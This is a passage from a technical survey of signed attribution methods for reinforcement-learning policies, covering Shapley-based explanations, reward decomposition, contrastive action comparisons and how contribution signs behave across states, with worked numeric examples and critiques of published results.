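The behaviour game is also limited, because it covers the probability of one action and ignores how the remaining probability is divided among the others. In another grid from Beechey and colleagues, the horizontal coordinate contributed more than the vertical one to the probability of the best move in one square, but both contributed equally to the return. Knowing the horizontal coordinate also made the worst move more likely, which cancelled its advantage.

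An input can also make the outcome worse. In a game where a taxi must collect a passenger before driving to a destination, before the pick-up the destination contributed negatively to the return. An agent that knows the destination but not where the passenger is waiting is more likely to drive straight to the destination. Such explanations are easy to get wrong, even for the people who designed the method. The same paper gave a plausible reason why the taxi's vertical coordinate mattered more than its horizontal one, but Beechey and colleagues later reported that they had accidentally swapped the two. They had considered only some of the combinations of known inputs that a Shapley value averages over.

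Contributions to one target can't be converted into contributions to another, so FastSVERL trains a separate Shapley model for each target. In Beechey and Şimşek's setup, only the behaviour model takes an action as well as a state as input.

### Why an action's number is a poor output

Programs usually store actions as numbers, and it is tempting to feed that number to an attribution tool. With two actions numbered 0 and 1, this works, because the average number is simply the probability of action 1. With three or more actions in no natural order, the sign depends on how the programmer happened to number them. Suppose that an input changes the action from coasting to braking:

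| Numbering | Number without the input | Number with the input | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake 1, coast 2, accelerate 3 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Coast 1, brake 2, accelerate 3 | 1 | 2 | +1 |
| Coast 1, accelerate 2, brake 3 | 1 | 3 | +2 |

Averaging can also hide an input's effect completely. In the earlier example, with left as 1, straight on as 2 and right as 3, a policy that turned left or right equally often had an average action of 2. If revealing another input makes the policy go straight on, the average is still 2, so that input gets a contribution of zero although it changed the action every time.

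*ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) provides related evidence from simple models trained to imitate game-playing policies. Its linear regression predicted an action's number and rounded it to the nearest valid one, while its logistic regression gave each action its own score. In the Atari game RoadRunner, which has 18 actions, logistic regression achieved 90.5% of the original policy's return for one training algorithm and 107.0% for another, while linear regression achieved almost none for either. Both models combine the inputs linearly before producing an action, so the gap most likely comes from how they represent actions.

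This experiment tested imitation rather than attribution, but an attribution that explains the action number relies on the same artificial scale. Qian and colleagues still use that scale for deterministic policies, where their attribution formula averages the actions themselves over matching states. Computing contributions to each action's probability or score separately avoids the problem.

### Should explanations preserve the action or the reward?

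*Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) argues that explaining actions is the wrong aim, because an agent's goal is to earn rewards. A car may avoid the same collision whether it steers left by 0.12 or 0.15, so an explanation that has to account for the exact angle may highlight details that make no difference to safety. Conversely, an agent may move right to catch one ball or to avoid another, and an explanation based on the action alone would be the same in both tasks.

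Their method trains a second network to dim parts of the camera image. The original policy receives the dimmed image and picks an action, and the second network is penalised if the reward differs from the reward for the original action. It is also penalised for leaving pixels bright, which forces it to keep only those needed to preserve the reward. Because the environment's reward has no usable gradient, they train the second network by reinforcement learning as well. The masks range from 0 to 1 and have no sign, but the method addresses a similar question to SVERL's outcome game.

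In the Duckietown driving simulator, masks trained to preserve the action highlighted the white lines on both sides of the lane and the yellow line in the middle, while masks trained to preserve the reward mostly highlighted the right-hand white line. When Yang and colleagues removed the lines one at a time, the policy did about as well without the yellow line, slightly worse without the left white line and much worse without the right one. When they changed their own method to preserve actions instead of rewards, the yellow line reappeared in the masks, so the difference came from the target, not the training procedure.

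They conclude that attention to the yellow line is redundant. The removal test supports this for the reward but not for steering, because a car can steer differently and still earn the same reward. In fact, they found that removing the yellow line made the actions chosen from masked images diverge more from the original ones, and adding two more yellow lines made them diverge less.

They also trained a new policy on roads without a yellow line and found that the action-preserving masks still highlighted the line. They take this as proof that the highlight is spurious, since the line was absent from training. But a network can respond to something it never saw in training, and an engineer would want to know if this one did.

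The ball example has a similar weakness as an argument against explaining actions. A trained network computes its action from the image and doesn't receive the reward function as an input. Two identical networks therefore move right for the same reasons, whatever the scoring rules. A reward-based explanation adds information about the task, which helps in judging whether the move was good but can't show how the network chose it.

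Yang and colleagues accept that the approaches complement each other. They say that inputs found by matching actions help users predict what the agent will do, while those found by matching rewards are more like a "safety boundary" that protects its performance. An accident investigator asking why the car swerved needs the inputs found by matching actions, while a road authority deciding which lines to repaint first needs those found by matching rewards.

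### Matching the output to the question

| Question | Output to explain |
|---|---|
| Why this action and not a particular alternative? | Margin between their logits or Q-values |
| What made a policy that samples its actions more likely to choose this one? | Probability of the action |
| Why did a policy that always takes its top-scoring action choose this one? | The decision, or the margin over the runner-up as a substitute |
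| Why did the controller steer or push this far in this direction? | Mean action, read relative to its baseline |
| Why does the network expect this action to turn out well or badly? | Q-value of the action |
| Which information helped the agent earn its return? | SVERL's outcome game |
| What makes this state look promising or dangerous? | Estimated return from the state |

The table omits single-action logits because an input's contribution to one can change sign without any change in the policy. Contributions to every action's logit are still worth computing, because an input's contribution to the margin between any two actions is the difference between its contributions to their logits. For input A in the braking example, this is 1 − 2 = −1. The subtraction works for occlusion, integrated gradients and Shapley values because all three are linear in the explained output, provided the baseline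 and removal rule stay the same. Probabilities require a separate calculation because they are not linear in the logits.

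## Why one action was chosen over another

Explaining why an agent took one action instead of another means explaining the margin between them, as in the Ms. Pacman ghost example. Some methods divide this margin among the policy's inputs, and others divide it among the consequences the agent expects from each action.

### Counterfactual Shapley values

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning*, the 2024 paper on counterfactual Shapley values, divides the difference between the Q-values of the best action a* and an alternative a. Its payoff for a set C of known inputs is

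v(C) = Q_C(s, a*) − Q_C(s, a),

where Q_C comes from a separate agent that trains with only the inputs in C. With no inputs, v is zero. A task with four inputs therefore takes 15 training runs. One variant replaces the two Q-values with the values of the states to which the actions lead, and another averages the difference over all the alternatives.

The paper claims that earlier Shapley methods could not do this. It argues that SVERL can't directly answer why an agent prefers one action to another because it explains expected returns, and it extends this criticism to every method based on Shapley values. The criticism is fair for SVERL's outcome game, which involves no rival action, but wrong for Shapley values in general, because linearity lets us subtract an input's contribution to one action from its contribution to another.

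This subtraction can use the attributions from SVERL's behaviour game. At the first junction in the road-sign example, Beechey and colleagues give the direction and the distance +0.25 each for turning right and −0.25 each for turning left. Each input therefore contributes +0.5 to the probability of right minus the probability of left. The two contributions correctly add up to 1, because this difference is 0 without the sign and 1 with it. Their 2023 paper, which the counterfactual paper criticises, had already compared its results with Shapley values applied to a policy.

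The counterfactual paper's own results illustrate the point. One of its test environments is a small grid where the best move from every square is to the right. From the middle square of the first column, its figures for the row and column coordinates are:

| Move | Contribution of row | Contribution of column |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 4.3 | 6.8 |
| Up | 3.2 | 5.8 |
| Down | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| Right compared with up | +1.1 | +0.9 |
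| Right compared with down | −1.2 | +3.2 |

The last two rows show the counterfactual Shapley values, which equal the ordinary Shapley values for one move minus those for the other, apart from rounding. The same is true of every comparison the paper reports for its two grids. The new payoff function therefore provides nothing beyond what you can get by subtracting ordinary Shapley values computed with the same retrained agents.

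The example also shows why an explanation needs to specify the alternative action. The row supports moving right over moving up, opposes moving right over moving down, and makes no difference between moving right and staying put. Its average contribution across the three alternatives is close to zero (the paper reports −0.1), and that negative sign describes none of the three comparisons well.

At least one negative value in the grid looks like a mistake. The paper gives the row a contribution of −1.2 for moving right from the bottom square of the first column instead of staying put. This figure uses contributions of 4.3 and 6.8 for the square on the right, but the rest of the table lists 5.5 and 5.5 for that square. With those values, the row would contribute 0.

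The results for the taxi game are harder to correct. In one state, the passenger is aboard and the taxi has reached the destination. Dropping the passenger off earns 20 points, while a failed pick-up loses 10 and still leaves the passenger to be dropped off, so dropping off is better by at least 10 points. With a baseline of zero, the four contributions should sum to the advantage of dropping off over the other action, but they sum to only 0.5. When dropping off is compared with one of the movement actions, they sum to −5.9, even though dropping off is the best action, so neither the signs nor the sizes of the contributions are reliable here.

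The paper also applies the method to FrozenLake, Minesweeper and a pendulum with 11 torque levels, but it has no independent measure of whether the explanations are right. The method differs from SVERL in its retraining, which is open to the earlier objection that an agent trained on fewer inputs solves a different problem. The retrained agent's Q-values may show how useful the inputs are for learning the task without showing how the original policy uses them.

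### The smallest set of reasons that decides

Inputs are not always the most useful things to compare. A racing car may swerve to get closer to the finish or to avoid a crash, and its designer may want to know which. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, split the reward into named types, such as fuel costs and crash penalties, and train the agent to predict a separate Q-value for each type. The total Q-value is their sum. For actions a and b, each type c then gives a signed reason:

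Δ_c = Q_c(s, a) − Q_c(s, b).

A positive Δ_c means that the agent expects action a to do better on that type of reward.

With many types, a chart of all the reasons can overwhelm the reader. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore look for a *minimal sufficient explanation*, which is the smallest set of supporting reasons that outweighs all the opposing ones:

1. Add up the sizes of the negative reasons.
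2. Sort the positive reasons from largest to smallest.
3. Take positive reasons from the top of the list until their sum exceeds the total from step 1.

Suppose the reasons are +5, +3, +1, −2 and −4. The negative reasons total −6. The largest positive reason, +5, does not outweigh them alone, but +5 and +3 total 8, so the explanation is {+5, +3} and the reader can ignore +1. Taking the largest positive reasons first always gives the smallest possible set, because no other set of the same size has a larger sum.

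A second set shows why every reason in the first is necessary. Removing the smallest reason from the first set, here +3, leaves 5. The second set is the fewest negative reasons whose sizes total more than 5. The −4 alone is too small, so the set is {−4, −2}. These total 6, so +5 would not have outweighed them without +3.

The explanation depends on how the designer divides the reward into types. If the designer had split the +5 into two types worth +2.5 each, the explanation would need three reasons instead of two. If the designer had merged the +5 and the −4 into one type, the chart would show a single +1 instead of the conflict between them.

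The reasons are also reliable only if the separate Q-values are accurate. An older training method, hybrid reward architecture (HRA), trains each Q-value as if the agent will later act to maximise that type of reward alone. Juozapaitis and colleagues tested it on a grid with cliffs, gold and treasure. When the HRA agent stood directly below the treasure, it walked into a wall until the episode ended. Its Q-value for gold was calculated as if it would fetch the gold later, but taking the treasure would have ended the episode first. The method Juozapaitis and colleagues prefer updates the Q-values for all reward types using the same next action, the one with the highest total Q-value. They prove that the separate Q-values converge to the correct values when the agent stores them in a table, but the proof doesn't cover neural networks.

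Two findings came from Lunar Lander, a game in which the agent fires a spacecraft's engines to land it safely. First, near the landing pad, the explanation for firing the main engine contained only velocity and distance to the pad. These were shaping rewards, which designers add to guide learning. The rewards for the real goal, landing without a crash, hardly affected the decision. Second, some of the HRA agent's Q-values for penalties were large and positive, although a sum of penalties can never be above zero. Juozapaitis and colleagues traced this to the training software, which had produced small positive values early on that later updates amplified. The total Q-value alone would probably not have revealed the fault.

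### Embedded self-prediction

Reward decomposition works when the total is a plain sum of its parts. Lin, Lam and Fern (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, allow the parts to be any quantities that the designer names, and allow the agent to combine them in a nonlinear way. Their agent computes a Q-value in two stages:

1. For each action, one network predicts the future totals of the named quantities, such as fuel use or damage to a base, if the agent takes that action and then follows its own policy.
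2. A second network turns these predictions into a Q-value.

The agent calculates each action's value from the predictions, so it can't choose an action without using them. To compare actions a and b, Lin and colleagues apply integrated gradients to the second network, with the predictions for b as the baseline. Each quantity's contribution is the difference between its two predictions multiplied by the network's average slope between them. The contributions add up to Q(s, a) − Q(s, b).

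Suppose a lander's Q-value is 100 × (chance of a safe landing) − (fuel used)². The agent predicts a chance of 0.9 and 4 units of fuel if it fires the main engine, and a chance of 0.7 and 2 units if it does nothing. The Q-values are 74 and 66. The better chance of landing contributes 100 × 0.2 = +20. The slope of the fuel term goes from −4 to −8 and averages −6, so the extra fuel contributes −6 × 2 = −12. The two contributions add up to 8, the difference between the Q-values.

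The contributions belong to the agent's predictions, not to its raw inputs. A positive contribution for "velocity" means that the agent predicts the chosen action will lead to a better velocity in future. It doesn't show how the current velocity reading affected the choice. This baseline would give every raw input a contribution of zero, because both actions start from the same state and each input would equal its baseline.

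Lin and colleagues tested the design in Lunar Lander, in CartPole (where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart) and in Tug of War, a strategy game they built in StarCraft II. They averaged performance over ten training runs. In the two simpler games, the final scores were statistically indistinguishable from those of standard Q-learning networks. In Tug of War, the agent with 17 named quantities won nearly 100% of its games. A network with the same structure but no training on the named quantities failed to learn, probably because it had to pass everything through 17 unlabelled numbers. Prediction errors were small by the end of training in all three games.

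The explanations cover individual cases, but some exposed mistakes. In CartPole, the cart was close to the right edge and the agent pushed left, mainly because of the cart's position. When Lin and colleagues mirrored the state, putting the cart close to the left edge, the agent still pushed left, and the explanation emphasised the pole's angle instead. The agent had apparently not learned how dangerous the left edge was.

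In Tug of War, players buy buildings that send units along a top and a bottom lane. In one state, the agent faced a large attack in the bottom lane and had 1,500 minerals to spend on defence. It bought a single building and lost. The explanation showed that the agent expected a larger purchase to defend the lane, but gave more weight to the damage its own units would later do in the top lane. Lin and colleagues found that the agent had probably never lost to such an attack in training. They call their explanations "sound" because the contributions add up to the agent's actual preference, but that preference can rest on a bad forecast, as it did here.

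A total over future time steps also doesn't show when each outcome is expected. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) predicts the expected outcome, such as a reward or an event, separately for each future time step up to a fixed limit. A comparison could then distinguish an action that risks a collision in the next second from one that risks it much later.

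### Many actions at once

If a policy has 18 actions, comparing the chosen action with every alternative takes 17 comparisons. The voting test by Chen and colleagues, mentioned earlier with integrated gradients, replaces these comparisons with one label per input, called a *behaviour-level attribution*, which names the action that the input contributes to most. The test then counts the labels as votes, either using only inputs within a set distance of the agent or giving nearer inputs more weight. The *agreement score* is the share of states in which the winning action is the one the policy takes.

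The ghost contributes −1 to the Q-value of going left and −5 to that of going right, so its label is "left". This label describes the ghost's effect sensibly, even though both contributions are negative. By linearity, an input never lowers the margin of its labelled action over any other action.

Chen and colleagues computed the scores on 7,419 frames of a simplified Pac-Man and on 6,000 frames of each Atari game. For the two Pac-Man games, only food had a vote. With the distance-weighted vote, the agreement scores were:

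| Attribution method | Simplified Pac-Man | Atari Ms. Pacman | Space Invaders | Breakout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| SARFA | 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Plain gradient | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.27 |

The simplified Pac-Man has four actions, so random guessing would score 0.25, and the gradient methods scored only slightly higher. Occlusion did much better there, but in the Atari games its votes picked the wrong action about two thirds of the time. Counting only inputs within the best distance for each game raised its score to 0.40 in Ms. Pacman and 0.46 in Breakout. These scores are somewhat inflated because Chen and colleagues report the distance that gave the highest agreement.

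A low score doesn't prove that the contributions are wrong, since the vote ignores their size. If three dots each contribute slightly to going left and a ghost contributes strongly to going right, the vote is three to one for left. The score depends on the attribution method, the distance rule and the vote together.

Comparing scores between policies may be more informative. Chen and colleagues applied the occlusion version to four networks from different stages of training, which won 0%, 8%, 49% and 90% of their games. Agreement with the votes of ghosts was about as high for the network that never won as for the better networks, but agreement with the votes of edible ghosts rose with the win rate. Chen and colleagues infer that the agent first learned to survive and only later to collect points.

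### Do people find contrasts easier?

People often explain an event by contrasting it with what they expected, which is a common argument for contrastive explanations of AI systems. Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, tested whether such explanations help people predict what a policy will do.

Participants saw a position in a 20-by-20 maze and predicted whether the agent would move up, down, left or right, or stay put. A decision tree beside the maze described the agent's whole policy. In the complete version, every branch ended in an action. In the contrastive version, some branches instead ended in "same as Alice", which referred to a simple policy participants had memorised: go up in one half of the maze, go down in the other, and stay put if the way is blocked.

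Narayanan and colleagues recruited 87 people online and excluded 36 who failed the practice questions, which left 51. Small trees had 4 or 5 end points and large ones had 9 or 10. Each participant answered one question per explanation type for each of the four size combinations.

| Tree sizes | Faster answers | Rated easier | Correct with complete tree | Correct with contrastive tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
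| Both small | No significant difference | Complete | 86% | 80% |
| Complete small, contrastive large | Complete | Complete | 83% | 72% |
| Complete large, contrastive small | No significant difference | No significant difference | 84% | 92% |
| Both large | Complete | No significant difference | 90% | 80% |

None of the differences in accuracy were statistically significant. Participants worked faster with complete explanations or found them easier whenever they were no larger than the contrastive ones, and complete explanations were never significantly worse. Forgetting Alice's policy can't explain this, because 98% of participants recalled it correctly when tested. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that keeping it in mind took extra effort.

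With only 51 participants, the study could have missed a modest benefit of contrastive explanations when the complete tree was large, and they might do better with still larger trees. It also tested descriptions of whole policies, not signed contributions to one decision. A chart showing why a car braked instead of swerving doesn't require the reader to memorise a second policy, so the burden that Narayanan and colleagues suspect may be smaller there.

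## Whether an input keeps its sign across states

At the first junction in the road-sign example, the sign's direction contributes +0.25 to the probability of turning right. At the second, where the vehicle turns left, it contributes −0.25 to that probability. The vehicle makes half its decisions at each junction, so the average contribution is zero. Beechey and colleagues prove that in SVERL's behaviour game, every input's contribution to the probability of a given action averages to zero over the visited-state distribution (how often each state occurs when the policy runs).

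### Why the contributions average to zero

The car with two inputs, the gap and the brake lights ahead, shows the pattern in four states:

| Gap | Brake lights ahead | Share of visited states | Contribution of gap to braking | Contribution of brake lights to braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | On | 0.3 | +0.20 | +0.30 |
| Short | Off | 0.2 | +0.28 | −0.28 |
| Long | On | 0.1 | −0.30 | +0.40 |
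| Long | Off | 0.4 | −0.22 | −0.18 |

If you multiply each contribution by the state's share and add up the column, both columns come to zero, apart from rounding.

The proof relies on the fact that, under conditional removal, v(C) is an average over the matching visited states. If only the gap is known, v is 0.7 in states with a short gap and 0.1 in states with a long one. Each kind of state occurs half the time, so v averages 0.4, which is also the overall probability of braking. This works for any set of known inputs, because averaging within groups of states and then across the groups gives back the overall average. For every set C, therefore,

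average of v(C and i) − average of v(C) = 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.

The Shapley value is a weighted sum of such differences, so it averages to zero too.

In their main text, Beechey and colleagues attribute the result to efficiency. Efficiency alone shows only that the contributions of all inputs sum to zero on average, so one input could still average +0.1 and another −0.1. Their full proof rules this out with the step about averaging within groups.

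Their proof covers conditional removal only. The result also holds for marginal removal if the replacement values come from the visited states, but this needs a separate derivation, which their paper doesn't give. Let m(C) be the average output when the inputs in C come from one randomly drawn visited state and all the others come from a second, independent draw. Both draws follow the same distribution, so swapping them doesn't change the average:

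m(C) = m(all inputs outside C).

Take any set C that leaves out input i, and let D contain every input except i and the members of C. By the swap, m(D and i) = m(C) and m(D) = m(C and i), so

m(D and i) − m(D) = −[m(C and i) − m(C)].

The Shapley formula gives C and D the same weight, because replacing c with n − c − 1 leaves c! (n − c − 1)! unchanged. The terms therefore cancel in pairs.

Neither proof requires the output to be a probability, so both also apply to an action's logit, a margin between two named actions or a Q-value. Beechey and colleagues state the corresponding result for SVERL's prediction game. The outcome game is different because each state has its own baseline. The direction contributes 0 to the outcome at one junction and +2.5 at the other, an average of +1.25. Beechey and colleagues leave open whether such an average is useful.

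The result can fail with a fixed baseline. In the linear braking policy, setting the gap's baseline to 1 makes its contribution −1 × (gap − 1). The gap averages 0 over the visited states, so its contribution averages +1. Using the average reading as the baseline fixes this for a linear policy but not for a curved one. For example, if a score is the square of an input that averages 0, that input's contribution is never negative. The result can also fail if the replacement values come from another source, such as old training data.

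Engineers can check whether the replacement values match the states they are explaining by averaging one input's contribution to a fixed output over a large random sample of visited states. If the average is well away from zero, the values probably don't match.

### What a zero average implies

An input's attributions average to zero over the visited states, so an input that contributes at all must support the action in some of those states and oppose it in others. For example, no input can support braking in every state the car visits, even if the policy is sensible.

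One sign can be much rarer than the other. For example, an input could contribute +0.02 in 95% of visited states and −0.38 in the other 5%. Someone who inspected 20 random states would have a 36% chance of seeing no negative contributions, and might conclude that the input always mildly supports the action.

The average no longer has to be zero if it includes only the states where the policy chose the action. Suppose the car samples its actions. When it brakes, the gap contributes +0.15 on average and the brake lights contribute +0.20.

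Under conditional removal, these averages can never be negative. Weighting each state by its probability of braking turns every term in the Shapley formula into

[average of v(C and i)² − average of v(C)²] / overall probability of braking.

Learning another input can only spread the values of v further apart around the same average, so the difference of squares is never negative. A chart that shows every input supporting the chosen action on average is therefore no evidence that the policy is sensible, because a policy that braked for the wrong reasons would produce the same pattern.

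With marginal removal, an input's average contribution can be negative. Suppose the inputs to the earlier linear policy are normally distributed, closing speed and gap have a correlation of 0.9, and the car brakes whenever the score is above zero. Over the states where it brakes, closing speed contributes an average of about +1.48 to the score and the gap about −0.54. The gap's average is negative because the car mostly brakes when closing speed is high, and at this correlation the gap is then usually wide, which counts against braking.

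### Summaries across many states

The most common summary is the mean absolute contribution, which averages the sizes of the contributions and ignores their signs. For the car, it is 0.23 for the gap and 0.26 for the brake lights. Qian and colleagues use it to rank the inputs of game-playing policies. This average shows how much each input matters, but not in which direction or under what conditions.

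Plotting an input's contribution against its value preserves the contribution's sign. For the linear braking policy under marginal removal, the plot for closing speed is a straight line that crosses zero at the average speed. The sign changes along the line, but closing speed always supports braking when it is above average and opposes it when it is below.

Beechey and colleagues give an equally regular example from a game with two dice. On each turn, the agent may re-roll either die, both or neither. The game then ends with probability one half, and the agent earns 1 point if the dice total at least 10. The best policy keeps fives and sixes and re-rolls everything else. In all 36 states, a die contributes negatively to the predicted return exactly when the policy re-rolls it. With a 3 and a 6, for example, the contributions are −0.22 and +0.23. The number on a die therefore determines the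 sign of its contribution, regardless of the other die.

*Sign consistency* is the share of a stated set of states in which an input's contribution has the same sign. In the car's table, the gap supports braking in 50% of all visited states, 75% of those with the brake lights on, and 100% of those with a short gap. All three figures describe the same policy, so a sign consistency figure cannot be interpreted without knowing which states it covers.

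Sign consistency also needs to be reported with the baseline. For the earlier heating controller with a baseline of 0 °C, room temperature opposes heating in every state above freezing, so its sign consistency is 100% in any normal building. That figure results from the baseline and would be the same whether the room was too cold or too warm. Sign consistency also ignores size, so an input that contributes +0.02 in 95% of states and −0.38 in the rest scores 95%, even though its rare negative contributions are 19 times as large. Reporting the average sizes of the positive and negative contributions alongside the percentage avoids this problem.

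An engineer can choose the set of states by the input's value, by situation (such as motorway driving) or by what the policy does. *STACHE* (2025) gives a precise way to do the last of these for policies with discrete states. Starting from one state, its search finds the connected set of nearby states in which the policy takes the same action, called a robustness region. Skilled policies tended to have small regions for actions that need precision, such as picking something up, and larger ones for general navigation. The method doesn't compute signed contributions, but measuring sign consistency inside such a region would show whether the policy keeps taking the same action for the same reasons.

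### Why a sign flips between time steps

For a sequence of decisions, we can also ask how often an input's sign changes from one step to the next. A change can have several causes, some of them harmless.

The policy with the lane signal separates two of them. Its braking score is 3 × closing speed × lane − closing speed. With a baseline of zero for both inputs, the Shapley value of closing speed is closing speed × (1.5 × lane − 1). Over three steps, it might change as follows:

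| Step | Closing speed | Lane signal | Contribution of closing speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | +0.5 |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | −0.5 |

Between steps 1 and 2, closing speed stays the same, but its contribution changes sign through an interaction: an obstacle appears in the lane and changes how closing speed affects the decision. Between steps 2 and 3, the obstacle stays, and the contribution changes sign again because closing speed itself falls below its baseline. To tell these two causes apart, one can recompute the input's contribution after changing only that input, and then after changing only the other inputs.

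If the car went straight from step 1 to step 3, the contribution would go from −1 to −0.5 and the sign would not flip. Either change alone would reverse the sign, but both together leave it negative. A count of flips can therefore miss real changes in an input's role.

Beechey and colleagues give a clear example of a sign flip caused by interaction between inputs. In a small grid, the agent starts in one of two neighbouring squares in the same row. The best move is east from the left square and north from the right one. The returns they report imply that the row coordinate contributes +2 to the outcome in the left square and about −0.17 in the right one, although the row is the same in both. An agent that knows only its row is more likely to go east than one that knows nothing, which helps in the left square and hurts in the right.

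Under conditional removal, correlation between inputs can cause flips even if the policy simply adds their effects. In the linear braking policy with a correlation of 0.9, the gap's contribution works out as

−0.1 × gap + 0.45 × closing speed.

If the gap stays at 1 while closing speed rises from 0 to 1, the gap's contribution goes from −0.1 to +0.35, even though the policy's use of the gap hasn't changed. Marginal removal would give −1 at both steps.

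A change in the explained output can also create or hide a flip. The direction's contribution to turning right flips between the two junctions, but its contribution to the chosen action is +0.25 at both, because the chosen action changes from right to left. Counting flips therefore requires a fixed output, such as the probability of one named action.

Estimation error can also make an input's sign appear to flip. With the earlier figures, a true contribution of +0.04 and a standard error of 0.03, independent estimates at two successive steps have opposite signs about one time in six, even though the true contribution has not changed. Using the same random orders and replacement states at both steps removes much of this noise. Counting a flip only if both confidence intervals exclude zero also helps.

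Recent papers measure how attributions change over time, but their measures can hide sign flips. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) defines a score based on the average size of the change in attributions between successive steps, where 1 means perfectly smooth. By this measure, a contribution that falls from +0.30 to +0.10 changes five times as much as one that goes from +0.02 to −0.02, although only the second changes sign. The paper's examples come from areas such as electricity forecasting, not reinforcement learning.

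*Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (2026) compares sets of SHAP values by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets point in the same direction. A sign change in a small contribution hardly affects this measure. For example, contributions of (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) have a similarity of 0.98. The SHAP values also explain a model that predicts whether an agent will succeed from features such as the number of steps, rather than a policy.

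Two papers do explain reinforcement-learning agents. *SafeRL-Lite* (2025) plots SHAP values over time for an agent that balances a pole. The values fluctuated early on, which the paper interprets as model uncertainty, and the pole's angle later became dominant. That interpretation may be correct, but even in a well-trained agent, the angle's contribution to pushing right should change sign whenever the pole swings to the other side. *Unveiling the Black Box* (2025) compares attributions for a cyber-security agent at training episodes 10 and 25. By episode 25, one successful probing action had become the main positive contributor, while inputs that recorded failures remained negative. Because the comparison is between stages of training, it doesn't show whether an input keeps its sign from state to state.

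The 2025 and 2026 literature does not seem to include a count of sign flips along a trained policy's trajectories. It is therefore still unclear how often signs flip in practice and how many of the flips are noise.

### A policy that always takes the same action

If a policy takes the same action with probability 1 in every state it visits, v(C) is 1 for every set C, so the baseline equals the output and conditional removal gives every input a contribution of zero.

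Qian and colleagues trained agents with three learning algorithms. The agents trained with one of these, A2C, chose the same action in every recorded state of both Atari games: action 8 in all 173,506 states of Ms. Pacman, and action 4 in all 278,159 states of RoadRunner. The SHAP values for both agents were negligible.

The networks may still use their inputs. A network's preferred action might lead the runner-up by 2 in some states and 9 in others, so the inputs affect the margin without changing the decision. Explaining the margin would reveal their influence and its direction. It also helps to check how often the policy takes each action before interpreting a chart full of zeros.

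An input that never varies also gets an attribution of zero in every state, because replacing it leaves its value unchanged, as happens under occlusion when an input already equals its mask. If a heating controller's set point is always 21 °C, every replacement value is also 21 °C. A fixed baseline of, say, 18 °C would give the set point a contribution, but it would mean running the policy on settings that it may never have been run on before.

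### Scoring states and paths instead of inputs

An explanation of a long sequence of decisions can also give credit to the states an agent passes through. Kobialka, Pferscher and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-based Explanations for Markov Decision Processes*, score a state s by its role in reaching a target state t:

importance of s = P(reach t, visiting s on the way) / P(reach t).

The importance of a state s is the share of successful runs that pass through it, and the importance of a path is the share that begin with it. If the policy isn't fixed, the method computes the lowest and highest scores that any policy with some chance of success could produce.

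In one model of a loan application, every successful applicant must pass through a state called Application+, so its lowest and highest scores are both 1. An applicant who becomes angry never gets the loan, so both scores for that state are 0. For applicants who apply directly, submitting an error-free application at the first attempt scores between 0.9 and 1. In another example, an agent must fetch a key and go through a door to cross a river of lava. Three squares are indispensable, six lava squares score 0, and most of the others are optional.

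These scores are never negative, so they can't distinguish a harmful state from an irrelevant one that successful runs never visit. A state can even get a positive score while making success less likely. Suppose that half of all runs take road A, where 20% succeed, and half take road B, where 80% succeed. Road A's importance is 0.2 because a fifth of the successful runs used it. But the overall success rate is 50%, so taking road A lowers the chance of success by 30 percentage points. Subtracting the overall success rate from each road's rate gives signed scores of −0.3 and +0.3. These average to zero over all runs, for the same reason that the contributions of inputs do.

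The lowest and highest scores are hard to find because importance is a ratio of two probabilities that both depend on the policy. Standard algorithms that improve one decision at a time can't optimise this ratio directly. For one set of loan applications, a search over all policies reached its one-hour limit on 66 of 258 problems. Kobialka and colleagues then considered only the policies with the highest chance of reaching the target. This keeps the denominator constant and allows a linear formulation, which solved all 258 problems in an average of 0.02 seconds.

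The method needs an explicit list of states and the probabilities of moving between them, and the largest case study has about 10,000 states. Kobialka and colleagues leave deep reinforcement learning to future work, so the method can't yet explain a driving policy that works from camera images.

Other methods do give signs to parts of a trajectory. *Backward explanations via redefinition of predicates* (2024) scores each action in a recorded history from −1 to 1 by its importance for an outcome such as winning. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026), a benchmark for agents that carry out long tasks, includes a simple method that reveals the trajectory one component at a time and records how the log-likelihood of a given behaviour changes:

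score of component i = log P(behaviour | components up to i) − log P(behaviour | components before i).

A component that makes the behaviour less likely gets a negative score. The scores add up to the total change in log-likelihood, so efficiency holds. But the method uses only the order the components occurred in, so if two messages contain the same instruction, the earlier one may get all the credit.

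## Tests of whether the sign is correct

A sign is correct only relative to a chosen reference. The reference can be the formula of a hand-written model, the direction the output moves when someone changes the input, or the signs given by other methods or by other models that do the task equally well.

These standards can conflict. The earlier policy scores 2x₁ − x₂ on two sensors with identical readings, and marginal removal gives x₂ a contribution of −1, which matches the formula. A policy that reads only x₂ chooses the same actions in every state that occurs, but for that policy marginal removal gives x₂ a contribution of +1.

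### Networks with a known formula

Nobody knows the true signs for an ordinary trained network. Designing the training data so that certain features determine the answer doesn't solve this, because the network may learn to use only some of them. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on images in which objects in the centre and at the edge were both meant to matter. The network reached 100% accuracy while ignoring the objects in the centre.

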